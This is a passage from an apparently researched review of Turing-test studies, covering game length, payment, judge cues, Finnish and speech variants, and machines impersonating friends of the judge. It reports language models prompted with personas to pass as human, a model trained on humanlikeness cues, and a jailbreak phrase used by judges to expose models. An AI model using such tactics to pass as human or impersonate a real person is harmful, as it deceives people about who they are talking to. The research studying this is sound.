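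GPT-5's 59% should be compared with GPT-4.5's 75.5% among Prolific participants, because GPT-4.5's overall figure of 73% includes students. The gap of 16 points is too large to be chance, but Temtsin and colleagues note that the experiment can't show whether the model or the time limit was responsible, since both changed. GPT-5 may be worse at this role than GPT-4.5, especially since Jones and Bergen had chosen the prompt because it worked well with GPT-4.5. If GPT-4.5 would have lost the same 9 points as LLaMa in longer games, the change of model would account for about 7 points, though this is a very rough division. Testing GPT-5 in five-minute games would largely separate the two effects.

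Temtsin and colleagues also observe that the models passed by a narrower margin than before, and they ask what would happen in a still longer game or one without a limit. The drop in LLaMa's win rate gives some reason to ask, but two game lengths are too few to show a trend. When a model's win rate falls to 50%, judges' verdicts are closer to guesses, so in that sense the model has become harder to tell from a person. Longer games would expose LLaMa only if its win rate kept falling to well below 50%.

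### Longer conversations within the same study

Judges could stop early in the five-minute games, so Jones and Bergen checked whether those who talked for longer were more often right. Overall, accuracy rose slightly with game length, but this could be chance (P = 0.17). Judges in longer games were more accurate against LLaMa (P = 0.0125), which Jones and Bergen take as a hint that extra time helped, but less accurate against ELIZA (P = 0.038).

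Extra time is very unlikely to have made ELIZA more convincing. More likely, judges who immediately recognised ELIZA ended the game, while those who hadn't recognised it kept playing. The same behaviour complicates the Canterbury data. It could also have hidden a benefit of extra time in the LLaMa games, or created a false one if careless judges were the ones who stopped early. When Jones and Bergen counted messages instead of minutes, none of the relationships were significant.

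In the fifteen-minute games, judges could not choose when to stop, although they could still write more or less. The number of messages made no detectable difference, either overall or for any single machine (all P > 0.5).

More text doesn't always help people who can only read. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants compared human group discussions with ones generated by GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B and had to identify the human discussion. The researchers expected longer discussions to be easier, but length had no significant effect (P = 0.36). Very short discussions did seem harder, which fits the idea that people need some material to judge. But at 16 posts, participants were close to chance again, perhaps because they had lost focus. A longer game mainly helps a judge by allowing more questions, and these participants couldn't ask any, so the result shows only that extra reading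 may not help.

Temtsin and colleagues suggest that people use simpler strategies under time pressure, and that a chatbot could "steal time" by sending long replies that leave the judge time for fewer questions. The typing delay in Jones and Bergen's games would have made this tactic possible, but their persona prompt specified brief replies, so GPT-4.5 probably didn't win this way.

### Expert and practised judges

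Turing said in 1952 that the judges should not be experts about machines. Temtsin and colleagues therefore excluded people in computer science and philosophy from the games with the computer. Their judges were still right nearly every time, so catching a poorly disguised model doesn't take expertise. It is less clear whether expertise would help against a well-disguised one.

Surveys of participants give little sign that judges who know more about AI are better at spotting the model. Knowledge of language models didn't predict accuracy in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. In the fifteen-minute games, neither that knowledge nor any other characteristic they measured predicted accuracy (all P > 0.14). In Rahimov and colleagues' simple game with a persona, participants who rated their AI experience as advanced did worse than those who rated it as intermediate, but the condition had only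 41 people, so the difference is probably due to chance.

None of these surveys tested experts. Someone who reads about chatbots and uses them every day has learned how they behave as helpful assistants, but a researcher who has studied hundreds of failed imitations would know where they tend to fail. Jones and Bergen leave open whether such expertise helps, and suggest recruiting specialists in AI or psychology to see whether anyone can reliably tell a model from a person.

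They also suggest letting judges practise with feedback. Their own judges got none, so a judge with a mistaken idea of how people write had no reason to give it up. Accuracy on Prolific varied with the number of games a judge had completed. Rahimov and colleagues report that it went down, and they consider this a sign of a badly designed test. The decline could also be due to tiredness, or to chance, since the students showed no such effect. Repetition without feedback is a poor way to learn, so the decline isn't evidence that people can't be trained.

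Common ground may have helped the students in San Diego, but unlike skill, it depends on who is playing. The judges and human witnesses at Canterbury all belonged to one university, and the prompt gave the machine little beyond the university's name and city, so judges could have asked about almost anything local. How much this contributed to their 97% is unknown, because no group of outsiders judged the same model.

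### Paying for the right answer

The students in San Diego received course credit and the Prolific workers received payment regardless of whether their verdicts were correct. In most real situations where it matters whether a stranger is a machine, such as when the stranger asks for money, people have more at stake and more reason to be careful.

Of the experiments discussed here, only the demanding game by Rahimov and colleagues paid for accuracy. Participants received $0.50, plus another $0.50 if the judge was right. Judges who guessed would win the bonus half the time, so perfect judging earned only 25 cents more on average than guessing. The demanding game also took about nine minutes, while the simple game paid a flat $0.50 for less than three and a half, so even judges who won the bonus earned less per minute than those in the simple game. Rahimov and colleagues acknowledge that money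 may have encouraged strategic guessing instead of real effort.

The format, time and screening changed along with the payment, so the higher accuracy can't be attributed to the bonus. Jones and Bergen list incentives among the things they have yet to test, and none of the other studies isolates the effect of paying judges to be right.

Higher stakes might even raise the model's win rate. Suppose a fifth of the judges who faced GPT-4.5 with a persona had clicked at random. They would have been right half the time, so the attentive judges must have been right in only about 21% of their games to bring overall accuracy down to 27%. A bonus that made every careless judge attentive would then have raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 73% to 79%. To expose the model, a bonus would have to make judges change their methods, for example by asking harder questions, and not just apply the same methods with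 more effort.

Researchers could test time and money together by randomly assigning each judge to a five- or fifteen-minute game, with or without a substantial bonus, and using the same model and prompt throughout. About 600 games, split evenly among the four combinations, would give a good chance of detecting a ten-point effect of either time or money.

### Human witnesses who don't try

A bonus for the judge gives an unmotivated human witness no reason to try harder. In Jones and Bergen's games, witnesses were told to convince the judge they were human but earned nothing extra for succeeding. They played from their own locations, and Temtsin and colleagues point out that researchers can't control an online player's surroundings. A phone call, for example, could make a person seem slow or evasive. At Canterbury, each witness played one game at a laboratory desk with a camera on, and these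 conditions may have made them easier to recognise as human.

Rahimov and colleagues paid their human witnesses the same $0.50 bonus when the judge was right, and their introductory screen described the game as two humans against one bot. This matches Turing's original game, where the second player tries to help the judge. Any improvement in their demanding version could therefore have come from the witnesses as well as from the judges.

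ELIZA's results limit how much the worst witnesses can explain. Some people may have made so little effort that they would have lost to any machine at all. If every one of ELIZA's wins in the fifteen-minute games came from such a witness, they made up 17% of the total. GPT-5 would have won all of its games against them, and a little arithmetic gives its win rate against everyone else:

(59.3% − 16.8%) ÷ (100% − 16.8%) = 51%

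In this worst case, GPT-5 only matched people who made some effort. The same calculation for GPT-4.5 in the five-minute games gives about 62% among students and 66% on Prolific, so witnesses who made no effort can't explain its lead.

Less extreme cases are harder to rule out. A person who answers every question with "not much, you?" would probably still beat ELIZA, which often repeats the judge's words, but might lose to a model playing a lively stranger. Paying human witnesses when judges recognise them as human would show how common this is. If GPT-5's win rate fell sharply with payment, part of its earlier success would have come from facing people who had no reason to try to convince the judge.

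### A $20,000 bet on a two-hour interview

The best-known proposal for a harder test comes from a 2002 bet, in which the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet the inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. They staked $20,000, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). Kapor explains in *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002) that to pass, a computer would have to communicate by text at least as competently as a person.

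*A Wager on the Turing Test*, from Writings by Ray Kurzweil, sets out rules under which a committee appoints three judges and three human witnesses for each trial. Each judge interviews the computer and the three witnesses online, spending two hours with each. The judges must not know the witnesses personally or by reputation, so a judge can't rely on shared memories. A full session has at least three trials.

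In Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute games, a judge had about seven and a half minutes for each of two witnesses. The bet allows two hours for each. In that time a judge could return to an early answer, set a demanding task, or teach the witness something and check later whether it has learned it. Jones and Bergen propose games of an hour or more, partly because longer games would be closer to frauds in which someone builds trust over many messages.

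Kurzweil was unimpressed when the Eugene Goostman chatbot made headlines in 2014, and he did not claim to have won the bet. He expected a long period of doubtful claims before a computer really passed. A model that wins a five- or fifteen-minute game hasn't met the bet's conditions either, since nobody has questioned it for two hours under these rules.

The bet's rules take many hours to produce few verdicts. In each trial, three judges interview four candidates, which makes twelve interviews and 24 hours of conversation. A session of three trials takes 72 hours but yields only nine verdicts on the computer, far too few to estimate a win rate with any precision. Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute experiment produced 396 verdicts in about 99 hours of game time. The bet's rules suit a contest that needs a winner, but a researcher who wants to know whether judges are right 50% or 60% of the time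 needs many more games.

*X-TURING* (2024) proposes a way to test long conversations that takes much less of people's time. Software generates most of the dialogue between a simulated user and the model, and human judges assess only the last few turns. This would show whether a model's writing becomes less humanlike as a conversation goes on. But the simulated user doesn't choose its questions to expose the model, and judges who assess only the last few turns can't spend an hour trying to expose it themselves.

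## What do judges go by, and which cues mislead them?

A longer game lets judges ask more questions, but this helps only if people and machines answer those questions differently. Most judges in the five-minute games asked things that a language model can answer easily. Jones and Bergen sorted what the judges did into categories, and one game could fall into several:

| What the judge did | Share of games |
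|---|---|
| Made small talk, for example about the witness's day or job | 61% |
| Asked about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences | 50% |
| Asked directly whether the witness was human | 19% |
| Tested awareness of the situation, such as the weather or the chat window | 13% |
| Tested knowledge or reasoning, including current events | 12% |

According to the preprint, Jones and Bergen used GPT-4o to assign the categories, so the shares depend on how accurately it classified the messages. At one point they describe the last figure as 12% of participants, but it is a share of games. Nobody judged more than four games, so the share of judges who asked at least one such question could be anywhere from about 11% to 43%.

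Judges who were Prolific workers more often asked about emotions or tried to get the witness to say something taboo, while student judges asked more logic and maths questions.

### Which questions went with correct verdicts?

Judges were right most often when they tried a jailbreak (a message meant to make a model abandon its instructions) or said something strange, such as nonsense words or a random string of letters. They were right least often when they asked about the weather or human experiences. The most successful approaches were fairly rare.

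This pattern has plausible explanations. Jones and Bergen point out that models are trained on a great deal of text about experiences such as being in love, so they can describe them well. Questions about the weather are easy to prepare for, because a model given its city and the local time can make a decent guess. Nonsense is harder, since the training text probably contains few natural replies to it. A jailbreak exploits the model's training to follow instructions, whereas a person told to ignore all previous instructions will probably be puzzled.

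But these are correlations, and Jones and Bergen say they can't tell whether the questions helped judges reach the right verdict or whether skilled judges tended to ask them. A judge who knows what a jailbreak is may also be good at recognising a model's style, and might have reached the right verdict after five minutes of small talk.

Judges may also have chosen their questions in response to the machine they were talking to. A judge who notices ELIZA repeating their words might type nonsense to see how it responds. Judges were right in 77% of games against ELIZA and in about 50% of games against the other machines. If half of the games with nonsense messages were against ELIZA, judges would have been right in about 63% of them even if typing nonsense did not help them. That is ten points above the overall accuracy of 53%.

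Pooling the two groups causes a similar problem. Students asked more maths questions and were more accurate with almost every kind of question, so maths questions would look useful in the pooled results even if they made no difference.

In their discussion, Jones and Bergen call jailbreaks "consistently more effective", but this analysis can't support a claim that strong. They suggest exploring whether people can learn such techniques. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning half of the judges to open with a jailbreak and the other half to open with a question about the witness's day. If the jailbreaks worked, the advantage might not last, because whoever writes the model's prompt can tell it to act confused when it receives one.

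### The reasons judges gave

The reasons judges gave for their verdicts most often concerned linguistic style (27%), such as a witness making a typo, followed by the flow of the conversation (23%), such as whether a witness kept avoiding questions. Many judges wrote only that they could just tell, and few mentioned knowledge or reasoning.

Style is an unreliable guide because a prompt can easily change it. Rathi and colleagues reproduce two games from their two-party study in which the judges were 100% confident and wrong. One judge took GPT-4o, which had been prompted to write informally, for a human because it used "texting language", such as "hbu" and "prob". The other took a real person for an AI, partly because the answers seemed "too robotic" and partly because the person planned to bring chips and guacamole to a Thanksgiving meal with friends. Judges in the Finnish study who relied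 on the witnesses' language were also wrong more often than right.

Judges in Jones and Bergen's games were most accurate when their stated reason was how a witness handled questions, or something the witness didn't know. One judge chose a witness as the human because the witness "didn't know something that any AI should know".

Ignorance can be good evidence that a reply came from a person. Suppose a judge asks for the capital of Burkina Faso, which one person in ten knows and the machine gets right nine times out of ten. If both say "no idea" when they don't know, a person is nine times as likely as the machine to give that reply.

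Now suppose the prompt makes the machine claim ignorance half the time. "No idea" is then only 1.8 times as likely to come from a person, but a correct answer is still five times as likely to come from the machine. To hide the difference completely, the machine would have to answer each question correctly only as often as people do, which for this question is one time in ten. It can't claim ignorance of everything either, because a witness who doesn't know what day it is also looks odd.

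Judges could use this cue only if the chat revealed what the witnesses knew, and they tested knowledge or reasoning in just 12% of games. Judges also gave their reasons after deciding, so some may have chosen a witness by feel and then looked for a reason to write down.

### Why did anyone pick ELIZA?

Judges picked ELIZA as the human in 31 of its 133 five-minute games. Some were probably careless, but many gave a reason that makes sense. One wrote that the witness was sarcastic, and another wrote "I don't think AI would be so rude". ELIZA can't intend sarcasm, but a judge who asks a simple question and gets their own words back may well take it as mockery.

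In the original ELIZA effect, people credited the program with understanding. These judges instead seem to have pictured an AI as a polite, fluent assistant like ChatGPT, and concluded that ELIZA was not an AI because it was neither polite nor helpful. In a three-party game, a friendly human who writes in full sentences can make this mistake more likely, because that person fits the judge's picture of an AI better than ELIZA does.

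Jones and Bergen conclude that the game measures how well a witness fits the judge's idea of a human, or how badly it fits the judge's idea of an AI, and so measures humanlikeness only indirectly. If rude chatbots became common, ELIZA would probably win less often, because judges would come to associate rudeness with AI.

### Do readers or other models judge better?

In a displaced test, people read transcripts of finished games and give their own verdicts. In an inverted test, a language model does this instead. Displaced tests matter in practice because people often come across bots by reading the bots' exchanges with others, for example on social media.

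Rathi and her colleagues ran both tests twice. In the first study, *GPT-4 is Judged More Human than Humans* (2025), the judges were human readers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The readers and the models were less accurate than the people who had asked the questions, and worse than chance overall. All three judged the best GPT-4 witness to be human more often than they did real people.

Asking one's own questions may help judges less than that study suggested. Its human readers were 16 points less accurate than the original judges, but they came from a different population. When Rathi and colleagues drew both groups from the same population, the gap shrank to 4 points, which could be chance. Readers in this second study agreed with the original verdict 68% of the time, up from 55% in the first. Unrelated verdicts would have agreed about half the time. People with similar backgrounds may share ideas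 about how humans and machines write, and so make the same mistakes.

These readers got no feedback, and their accuracy did not improve over their 50 transcripts. Knowing more about language models or having more experience with them made no detectable difference either.

GPT-4o, the model that judged in the second study, did worse than the readers, largely because it called most witnesses human. It gave much the same kinds of reasons as people, but was more likely to cite politeness and perfect grammar as signs of an AI, and informality and humour as signs of a human. A prompt asking for informal messages with mistakes was therefore well suited to fooling it, and nearly always did.

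GPT-4o was also less accurate on longer transcripts. The extra text may have misled it, or games with more convincing machines may simply have lasted longer.

Watt proposed the inverted test in 1996 for a different purpose, which was to examine a machine's "naive psychology", its everyday grasp of how minds behave. By his criterion, a machine passes as a judge if it makes the same distinctions and mistakes as people, even if another machine would be more accurate. GPT-4o did badly by this criterion too, because it agreed with the human judges less than they agreed with each other. But the human judges also disagreed with each other quite often, so it is unclear whose verdicts a machine should match.

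Detection software can do better than people, at least with written texts. In *TURING*, Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026) tested two automatic detectors that reached 88% accuracy, clearly higher than the human participants' accuracy. The detectors analysed AI-generated text rather than live chats, where a witness who sends four short messages gives a detector much less to analyse.

### Noticing a cue and knowing what it means

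Hasan, Zhao and Hoque looked for cues in the transcripts of Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. For *HAL*, they kept the 557 games in which both conversations were at least 50 words long. The original judges had correctly identified the human in 55% of these. Six language models then read both conversations from each game, in random order, and tried to identify the human. GPT-5, a newer model than GPT-4o, did best and was right in 65% of the games, more than the original judges.

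GPT-5 also gave several reasons for each choice, and the researchers condensed these 2,735 reasons into 32 traits, such as "uses lowercase texting style". In a second task, each language model rated one witness's messages at a time from 1 to 5 on every trait. The researchers then used logistic regression, a statistical method, to work out from games with known answers how much weight to give each rating. Guessing would be right half the time in both tasks.

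| Language model | Chose the human itself | Rated traits, regression decided |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65% | 77% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54% | 71% |
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 74% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 46% | 67% |
| GPT-OSS, 120 billion parameters | 40% | 74% |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion parameters | 39% | 71% |

The two GPT-OSS models' own verdicts were less accurate than chance, but their ratings contained enough information to classify more than 70% of witnesses correctly. The models evidently detected differences between people and machines but misinterpreted them. Human judges probably did something similar when judging GPT-4.5.

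Unlike the judges, the regression was trained on the correct answers to most of the games before it classified the rest. Many people served as witnesses in several games, so the training games may have included some of the writers it later classified. Its 77% result shows that the chats contain usable evidence, but not that a person could find it in five minutes.

Hasan and his co-authors then reduced the list to 16 traits, which lowered accuracy only slightly. A witness's humanlikeness score is:

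Score = (rating 1 × weight 1) + … + (rating 16 × weight 16) − 2.662

Each weight can be converted into odds by raising e, about 2.718, to that power. These are eight of the traits:

| Trait | Weight | One more point multiplies the odds of "human" by |
|---|---|---|
| Brief, casual replies without over-explaining | 1.37 | 3.9 |
| Small typos and uneven punctuation | 0.71 | 2.0 |
| Lowercase texting style | 0.47 | 1.6 |
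| Admits not knowing something | 0.12 | 1.1 |
| Casual slang and abbreviations | −0.22 | 0.8 |
| Casual, playful humour | −0.31 | 0.7 |
| Natural follow-up questions | −0.43 | 0.7 |
| Natural, idiomatic phrasing | −0.73 | 0.5 |

All eight traits came from lists of supposedly human habits, but witnesses rated higher on any of the last four were more likely to be the machine when the other ratings were equal. Slang is the easiest to explain, because the persona prompt asked for it, while the Prolific workers were 39 on average and had no reason to write like teenagers. A judge who treats slang as proof of a human may therefore choose the machine.

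The weights are hard to interpret individually because the traits overlap. Slangy messages are usually also brief and casual. If brevity already gives a witness a high score, the regression may give slang a negative weight to compensate, even though slang on its own could be a weak sign of a human. The researchers also warn that the weights describe these games and are not a universal measure of humanlikeness.

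The score did carry over to 146 medical conversations, half with human patients and half with an AI patient. If we pick one conversation of each kind at random, the human patient has the higher score about 91% of the time. But the AI was GPT-3.5-turbo, which is much older than GPT-4.5, so this was probably an easier comparison.

### Training a model on the cues

Hasan and his colleagues used the score to train models to sound more human. They had several models generate conversations between a patient and a doctor, scored the conversations, and trained seven open models to prefer the higher-scoring one in each pair. They then asked 69 people on Prolific to play the doctor, chat with two AI patients side by side and say which seemed more human.

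The trained version of Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, won 62% of its comparisons. The untrained version won 54% and GPT-4o-mini 34%. Each model was in a little over 200 comparisons, so the 8-point gap between the two versions of Qwen could partly be chance. No human patients took part, so the experiment shows only that the trained model seemed more human than other chatbots, and it might still lose most of its games against people.

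Training changed the model most on the trait with the largest weight, which was brief and casual replies. Of the 55 participants who explained their choices, 22 mentioned brevity. Brief and casual replies were also the strongest sign of a human in Jones and Bergen's transcripts, but they will become less useful to judges if more developers train their models to be brief.

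## Does the result hold in other languages, in speech, and for particular groups or persons?

Jones and Bergen ran their five-minute games with both students and online workers to check that the result didn't depend on one group. But both groups typed in English to strangers, and Segersven and Henttonen point out that the participants were all in the United States. Other researchers have since changed the language, played recorded speech to people, or had the machine imitate a rock climber or a friend of the judge. The machines did much better in some of these tests than in others.

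### Finnish judges

Segersven and Henttonen expected that it would be hard for a language model to pass in Finland, and they preregistered the hypothesis that judges would do better than chance. Models are trained on much less Finnish text than English. Everyday Finnish also differs markedly from the formal written language, so published text may be a poor guide to how people chat. Finns use AI a lot, which could help them recognise its style. In an earlier imitation game, even second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland had trouble passing as majority Finns.

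The machine was ChatGPT 5.2, using the persona prompt it had written for the purpose. Sixty-six people signed up through Tampere University in May 2026, and 36 finished. Each participant judged and answered at the same time, on the same screen. A judge's question went to another participant and to the model, and both answers appeared together, so judges could not use reply speed as a cue. The judge then chose which answer they thought was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. After at least three questions, the judge gave a final verdict.

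These games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes, compared with fifteen minutes for the games with GPT-5. But the Finnish judges asked only five questions on average and also had to answer somebody else's questions, while judges in the fifteen-minute games typically sent each witness about 11 messages. The study therefore provides little evidence of how a model would perform under an hour of determined questioning.

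The final verdicts were almost evenly split, with an identification ratio of 0.03. The individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.97, so the 95% interval is 0.03 ± 2.03 × 0.97 ÷ √36, or about −0.30 to 0.36. Converting some of Jones and Bergen's results to the same scale shows how much this range leaves open:

| Machine, all with a persona prompt | Judges right | Judges wrong | Identification ratio |
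|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, five minutes, both US groups | 69 | 185 | −0.46 |
| GPT-5, fifteen minutes, Prolific | 61 | 89 | −0.19 |
| ChatGPT 5.2, Finnish | 17 | 16 | 0.03 |
| LLaMa, five minutes, US students | 59 | 49 | 0.09 |

Only GPT-4.5's ratio lies outside the Finnish interval. The model tested in Finnish may have done as well as GPT-5 did in English, or judges may have been able to spot it in two games out of three.

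Segersven and Henttonen say they expected judges to beat chance, but the judges didn't. They also predicted that Finns would do better than judges in comparable American studies, and they did better than the Americans who faced GPT-4.5. But the model, the prompt and the format were all different, so the language may have had no effect.

### Why everyday Finnish misled them

Sixteen participants cited colloquial language as a reason for a total of 23 interim verdicts, and they always took it as a sign of a human. They were right twice and wrong 15 times, and the other six verdicts counted as undecided. If colloquial language were unrelated to who was writing, a record this poor would occur only about once in 850 tries. In this study, then, it was more likely to indicate the machine. Without these verdicts, the judges' record on individual questions would have been 64 right and 55 wrong, instead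 of 66 right and 70 wrong.

In one example from Segersven and Henttonen, the judge asked the witnesses what advice they would give their 10-year-old selves. One recommended worrying less about other people's opinions, and the other recommended taking up exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin at 18. The judge ignored the advice and chose the first witness because of a missing comma and a word written in its spoken form.

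The model was imitating a young adult who writes casually. The people who signed up were 37 years old on average, and some may have written more carefully than usual because they were taking part in a university study. This would explain why the model was often more colloquial than the people. Slang was similarly misleading in the transcripts of Jones and Bergen's games.

In earlier imitation games between people, by contrast, language was consistently the most accurate clue, because outsiders failed to write like locals. Finnish judges may have relied on a method that works well against human outsiders.

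Judges did somewhat better when they looked for signs of a personal life, such as memories, tastes and feelings, with an identification ratio of 0.14 for these verdicts. But judges who used this approach at least once were less confident at the end than those who never did. These comparisons are rough because the two researchers initially disagreed about how to classify 39% of the verdicts.

The instruction to match the length of the human's answer may also have removed a useful clue, because brief, casual replies were the strongest sign of a human in Jones and Bergen's transcripts. Segersven and Henttonen don't know how much the instruction helped the model, and they suggest running the game with and without it.

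### Passing as a rock climber

Sociologists used imitation games to study social groups long before language models could play them. In Harry Collins and Robert Evans's version, a judge who belongs to the group questions another member and an outsider who is pretending to belong.

Collins and Evans were interested in interactional expertise, their term for the ability to talk like a practitioner without being able to do the work. Someone who has spent years among physicists might discuss an experiment convincingly but be unable to run it. People normally acquire this ability by spending a long time with members of the group and learning things that nobody writes down.

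A language model is an unusual outsider to climbing because it has read a lot of what climbers write but has never climbed or spent time with them. In *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?*, Segersven and Arminen (2025) reported a pilot study in which rock climbers could ask anything they thought would distinguish a fellow climber from ChatGPT-4. The model passed in several areas of climbing talk. According to Segersven and Henttonen's summary of the study, its answers had the right slang and facts but were unconvincing about fear and the discipline of training.

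Typing was meant to keep the body out of the game, but the climbers asked about it anyway. The result doesn't show that models can never answer such questions well, because the study was small and tested an older model. A newer one could learn from the many things climbers have written about fear. It would also help to know how a person who has never climbed would answer the same questions.

The result appears to conflict with Jones and Bergen's games, in which judges did especially badly when they asked about human experiences. What the judges knew may explain the difference. A judge has little reason to reject a sensible answer about being in love, because almost any such answer could come from some stranger. But a climber knows what it is like to be frightened halfway up a rock face and may notice when an answer is only generally true. In the Finnish study, where the group was as broad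 as "Finns", answers about physical surroundings and sensations did not help the judges, although the judges relied on such answers in only 14 verdicts.

If this explanation is right, a model should do worse when the judges belong to a close group that shares a lot of experience. Kone Foundation's *What sets us apart* describes a plan for games with climbers, vegans and scientists, chosen to test three suspected weaknesses of AI: lack of a body, morality and unwritten knowledge. Using the same model and procedure with all three groups would be more informative than comparing a Finnish study of one model with a study of climbers that used another.

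### Speech

Judges in typed tests also don't hear the machine's voice. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran what they describe in *Human or Machine?* as the first Turing test of speech-to-speech systems, which listen to a person and answer aloud. They tested nine systems, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.

Volunteers recorded conversations of about 20 to 60 seconds with the systems in a studio. Li and colleagues put these, along with recordings of two people talking, into an online game where 397 players judged whether the second speaker was a human or a machine. The players couldn't question the speakers, so this was a spoken version of the displaced test.

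The players gave 2,968 verdicts. They called real people human in 87% of the English recordings and 70% of the Chinese ones. They called the systems human in 7% to 31% of recordings, depending on the system and language. Li and colleagues compare the systems' rates with 50%, but the rate for real people is a better benchmark because players judged one recording at a time. The systems' rates were well below both.

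Several features of the design favoured the machines. Li and colleagues removed recordings in which a system admitted to being an AI. They also removed many of the human conversations that contained interruptions, because the systems couldn't yet interrupt naturally. They evened out the pauses between speakers so that a slow response wouldn't reveal the machine.

The prompts probably hurt the systems' performance. A typical prompt told the system to play a friend back from a holiday in Europe, to sound more human and not to mention its identity. Nobody had developed these characters over hundreds of games, as Jones and Bergen had done for text. Better prompts might have raised the systems' scores, but they probably would not have fixed how the voices sounded.

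To find out what was wrong, Li and colleagues had people rate the recordings on 18 traits. The systems came close to humans in remembering what had been said, staying logical and pronouncing words correctly. They did badly in three other areas:

- **Vocal delivery.** Rhythm and intonation were too regular, stress fell weakly or on the wrong words, and there were few hesitations or breaths.
- **Emotion.** The words expressed less feeling than a person's would, and the voice expressed even less than the words.
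- **Persona.** The systems were too formal, and too quick to agree, apologise and thank. One example of the style greets a plan to spend five days in Korea as a "fantastic choice".

The researchers also made 144 conversations with text-to-speech software. Some scripts were lightly edited from real human conversations, and GPT-4o wrote others. Players judged these recordings human in 26% to 38% of cases, a higher rate than for most of the speech systems but far lower than for real people. This suggests that a suitable script isn't enough if the voice sounds wrong. But the software produced both voices, which may have made the recordings sound stranger than recordings of a person talking to a machine.

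Experience with AI seemed to help. The players most familiar with it were right 79% of the time and the least familiar 64%. In Jones and Bergen's text games, knowledge of language models made no detectable difference, perhaps because a persona prompt hides the familiar style of a text chatbot, while the speech systems still sounded like the voice assistants people know. An audio model that Li and colleagues trained on the trait ratings was right 96% of the time, compared with 73% for the players.

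The nine systems date from 2024 and 2025, and Li and colleagues finished counting verdicts in September 2025. Newer systems may sound much more natural, so the results are poor evidence of how today's systems would do. The recordings also can't show what happens in a live call, where a listener can interrupt or ask the speaker to repeat something.

In *The conversational action test*, Albert, Housley and colleagues (2025) propose an evaluation closer to such use. They compare telephone service calls with an AI agent to similar calls between people, looking at what the speakers do in each. An analysis like this could find failures that a listener would miss in half a minute of small talk.

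### Imitating a friend of the judge

In an ordinary imitation game, the machine can invent a person. Wellyanto and colleagues designed the Personal Imitation Game to test whether a machine can imitate a real person to judges who know that person. The judge chats with two players who both claim to be the same friend of the judge. One is the friend, called the target, and the other is an impersonator. All three write in one chat room for up to ten minutes, so the impersonator can read the target's messages.

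The players must discuss a set problem, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. The rules forbid personal questions unrelated to the topic, such as what the judge gave the target for their last birthday. This stops judges from ending the game with one question, but it also removes the most obvious way to check a friend's identity.

Wellyanto and colleagues first ran 30 rounds with ten groups of three friends. Judges identified the target in 17 rounds (57%), too few to distinguish from chance in a sample this small. Closeness didn't clearly help. The judge in the closest group was wrong every time, while the judges in the next two closest groups were always right. Wellyanto and colleagues suggest that close friends are better at recognising each other but also at imitating each other.

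The paper's lead author was the target in the machine's games. The system used Gemini 1.5 Pro and an archive of about 434,000 messages from his conversations between 2013 and 2024. For each reply, software searched the archive for the 50 passages most relevant to the current chat and added them to a prompt that also contained his personality test results, a description of his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography.

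Twenty of his friends took part, without knowing that one of the players might be a machine:

| Who claimed to be the author | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The machine and a friend of his | Judges chose the machine in 7 of 10 games | 40–89% |
| The machine and the author himself | Judges chose the author in 13 of 20 games | 43–82% |

Neither result differs significantly from chance. The machine may be a better impersonator than the author's friends, and the author may be more convincing than the machine, but the intervals are too wide to establish either. The author was also handicapped by playing two games at once, answering each in turn.

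The friends were trying to recognise a person rather than detect a machine. When the researchers asked afterwards, only six of the 20 said they had suspected an AI. Several had noticed that the machine overdid the author's style. It used too many emojis, repeated the same greeting and used one of his catchphrases at the wrong point. One friend called the player incompetent and became suspicious when the player didn't object. In another game, the author mentioned New Orleans, where he and the judge had been to a bachelor party. The machine had access to the exchange but didn't follow up on it.

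### Friends and strangers reading the same replies

*IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, with 114 participants and imitations of 12 people they knew. In each three-minute conversation, a participant talked to either the real person or a machine. Participants found out which it was after every conversation, so unlike Jones and Bergen's judges, they could learn from their mistakes.

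Participants accepted the real person in 71% of conversations, GPT-4o in 5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 25%, although both models had a sample of the person's messages and could look up facts from past conversations. These models often sounded too polished and enthusiastic. A small Llama model with 8 billion parameters did better after Shi and colleagues trained it on the person's messages, reaching 44% with the full set of messages and access to past facts.

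The simple formula relating the two formats converts 44% against 71% into a three-party win rate of about 37%, while the standard d′ conversion gives about 32%. In the Personal Imitation Game, the machine won 7 of 20 games against the author, or 35%. The agreement is probably partly luck, since the 35% comes from only 20 games and the two systems were very different.

These studies suggest that a friend is harder to fool than a stranger, but they can't isolate the effect, because the machines' task also changed. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) kept the replies the same and changed only the judges. They built five imitations of one volunteer from about ten years of private messages. Judges saw six replies to a question, the volunteer's own and one from each imitation, and ranked them by how likely the volunteer was to have written them. Seven judges had known the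 volunteer for at least three years, and the other five were strangers who had read a short profile.

The friends ranked the real reply first most often. The strangers didn't, and significantly preferred one imitation to it. That imitation came from a model that could look up old messages but had no training on the volunteer's style. Imitations without this training did worst among the friends. A reply could therefore seem right to a stranger but wrong to someone who knew how the volunteer wrote.

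Training mainly helped with style in everyday chat, while looking up old messages helped with opinions and preferences. The friends found imitations that combined both methods the most convincing, but still less convincing than the real replies. The study covers one volunteer and 12 judges who each ranked many replies, so its very small P values exaggerate how far the finding would generalise. It also used single replies, so judges could not follow up.

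GPT-4o took part in several of these tests, so its results give a rough idea of how much the setting matters. A higher d′ means that judges separated it from people more easily:

| What GPT-4o had to imitate | GPT-4o accepted | Real people accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger, by text in English | 77% | 71% | −0.19 |
| A speaker in a Chinese recording | 23% | 70% | 1.26 |
| A speaker in an English recording | 26% | 87% | 1.76 |
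| A person the judge knows, by text | 5% | 71% | 2.15 |

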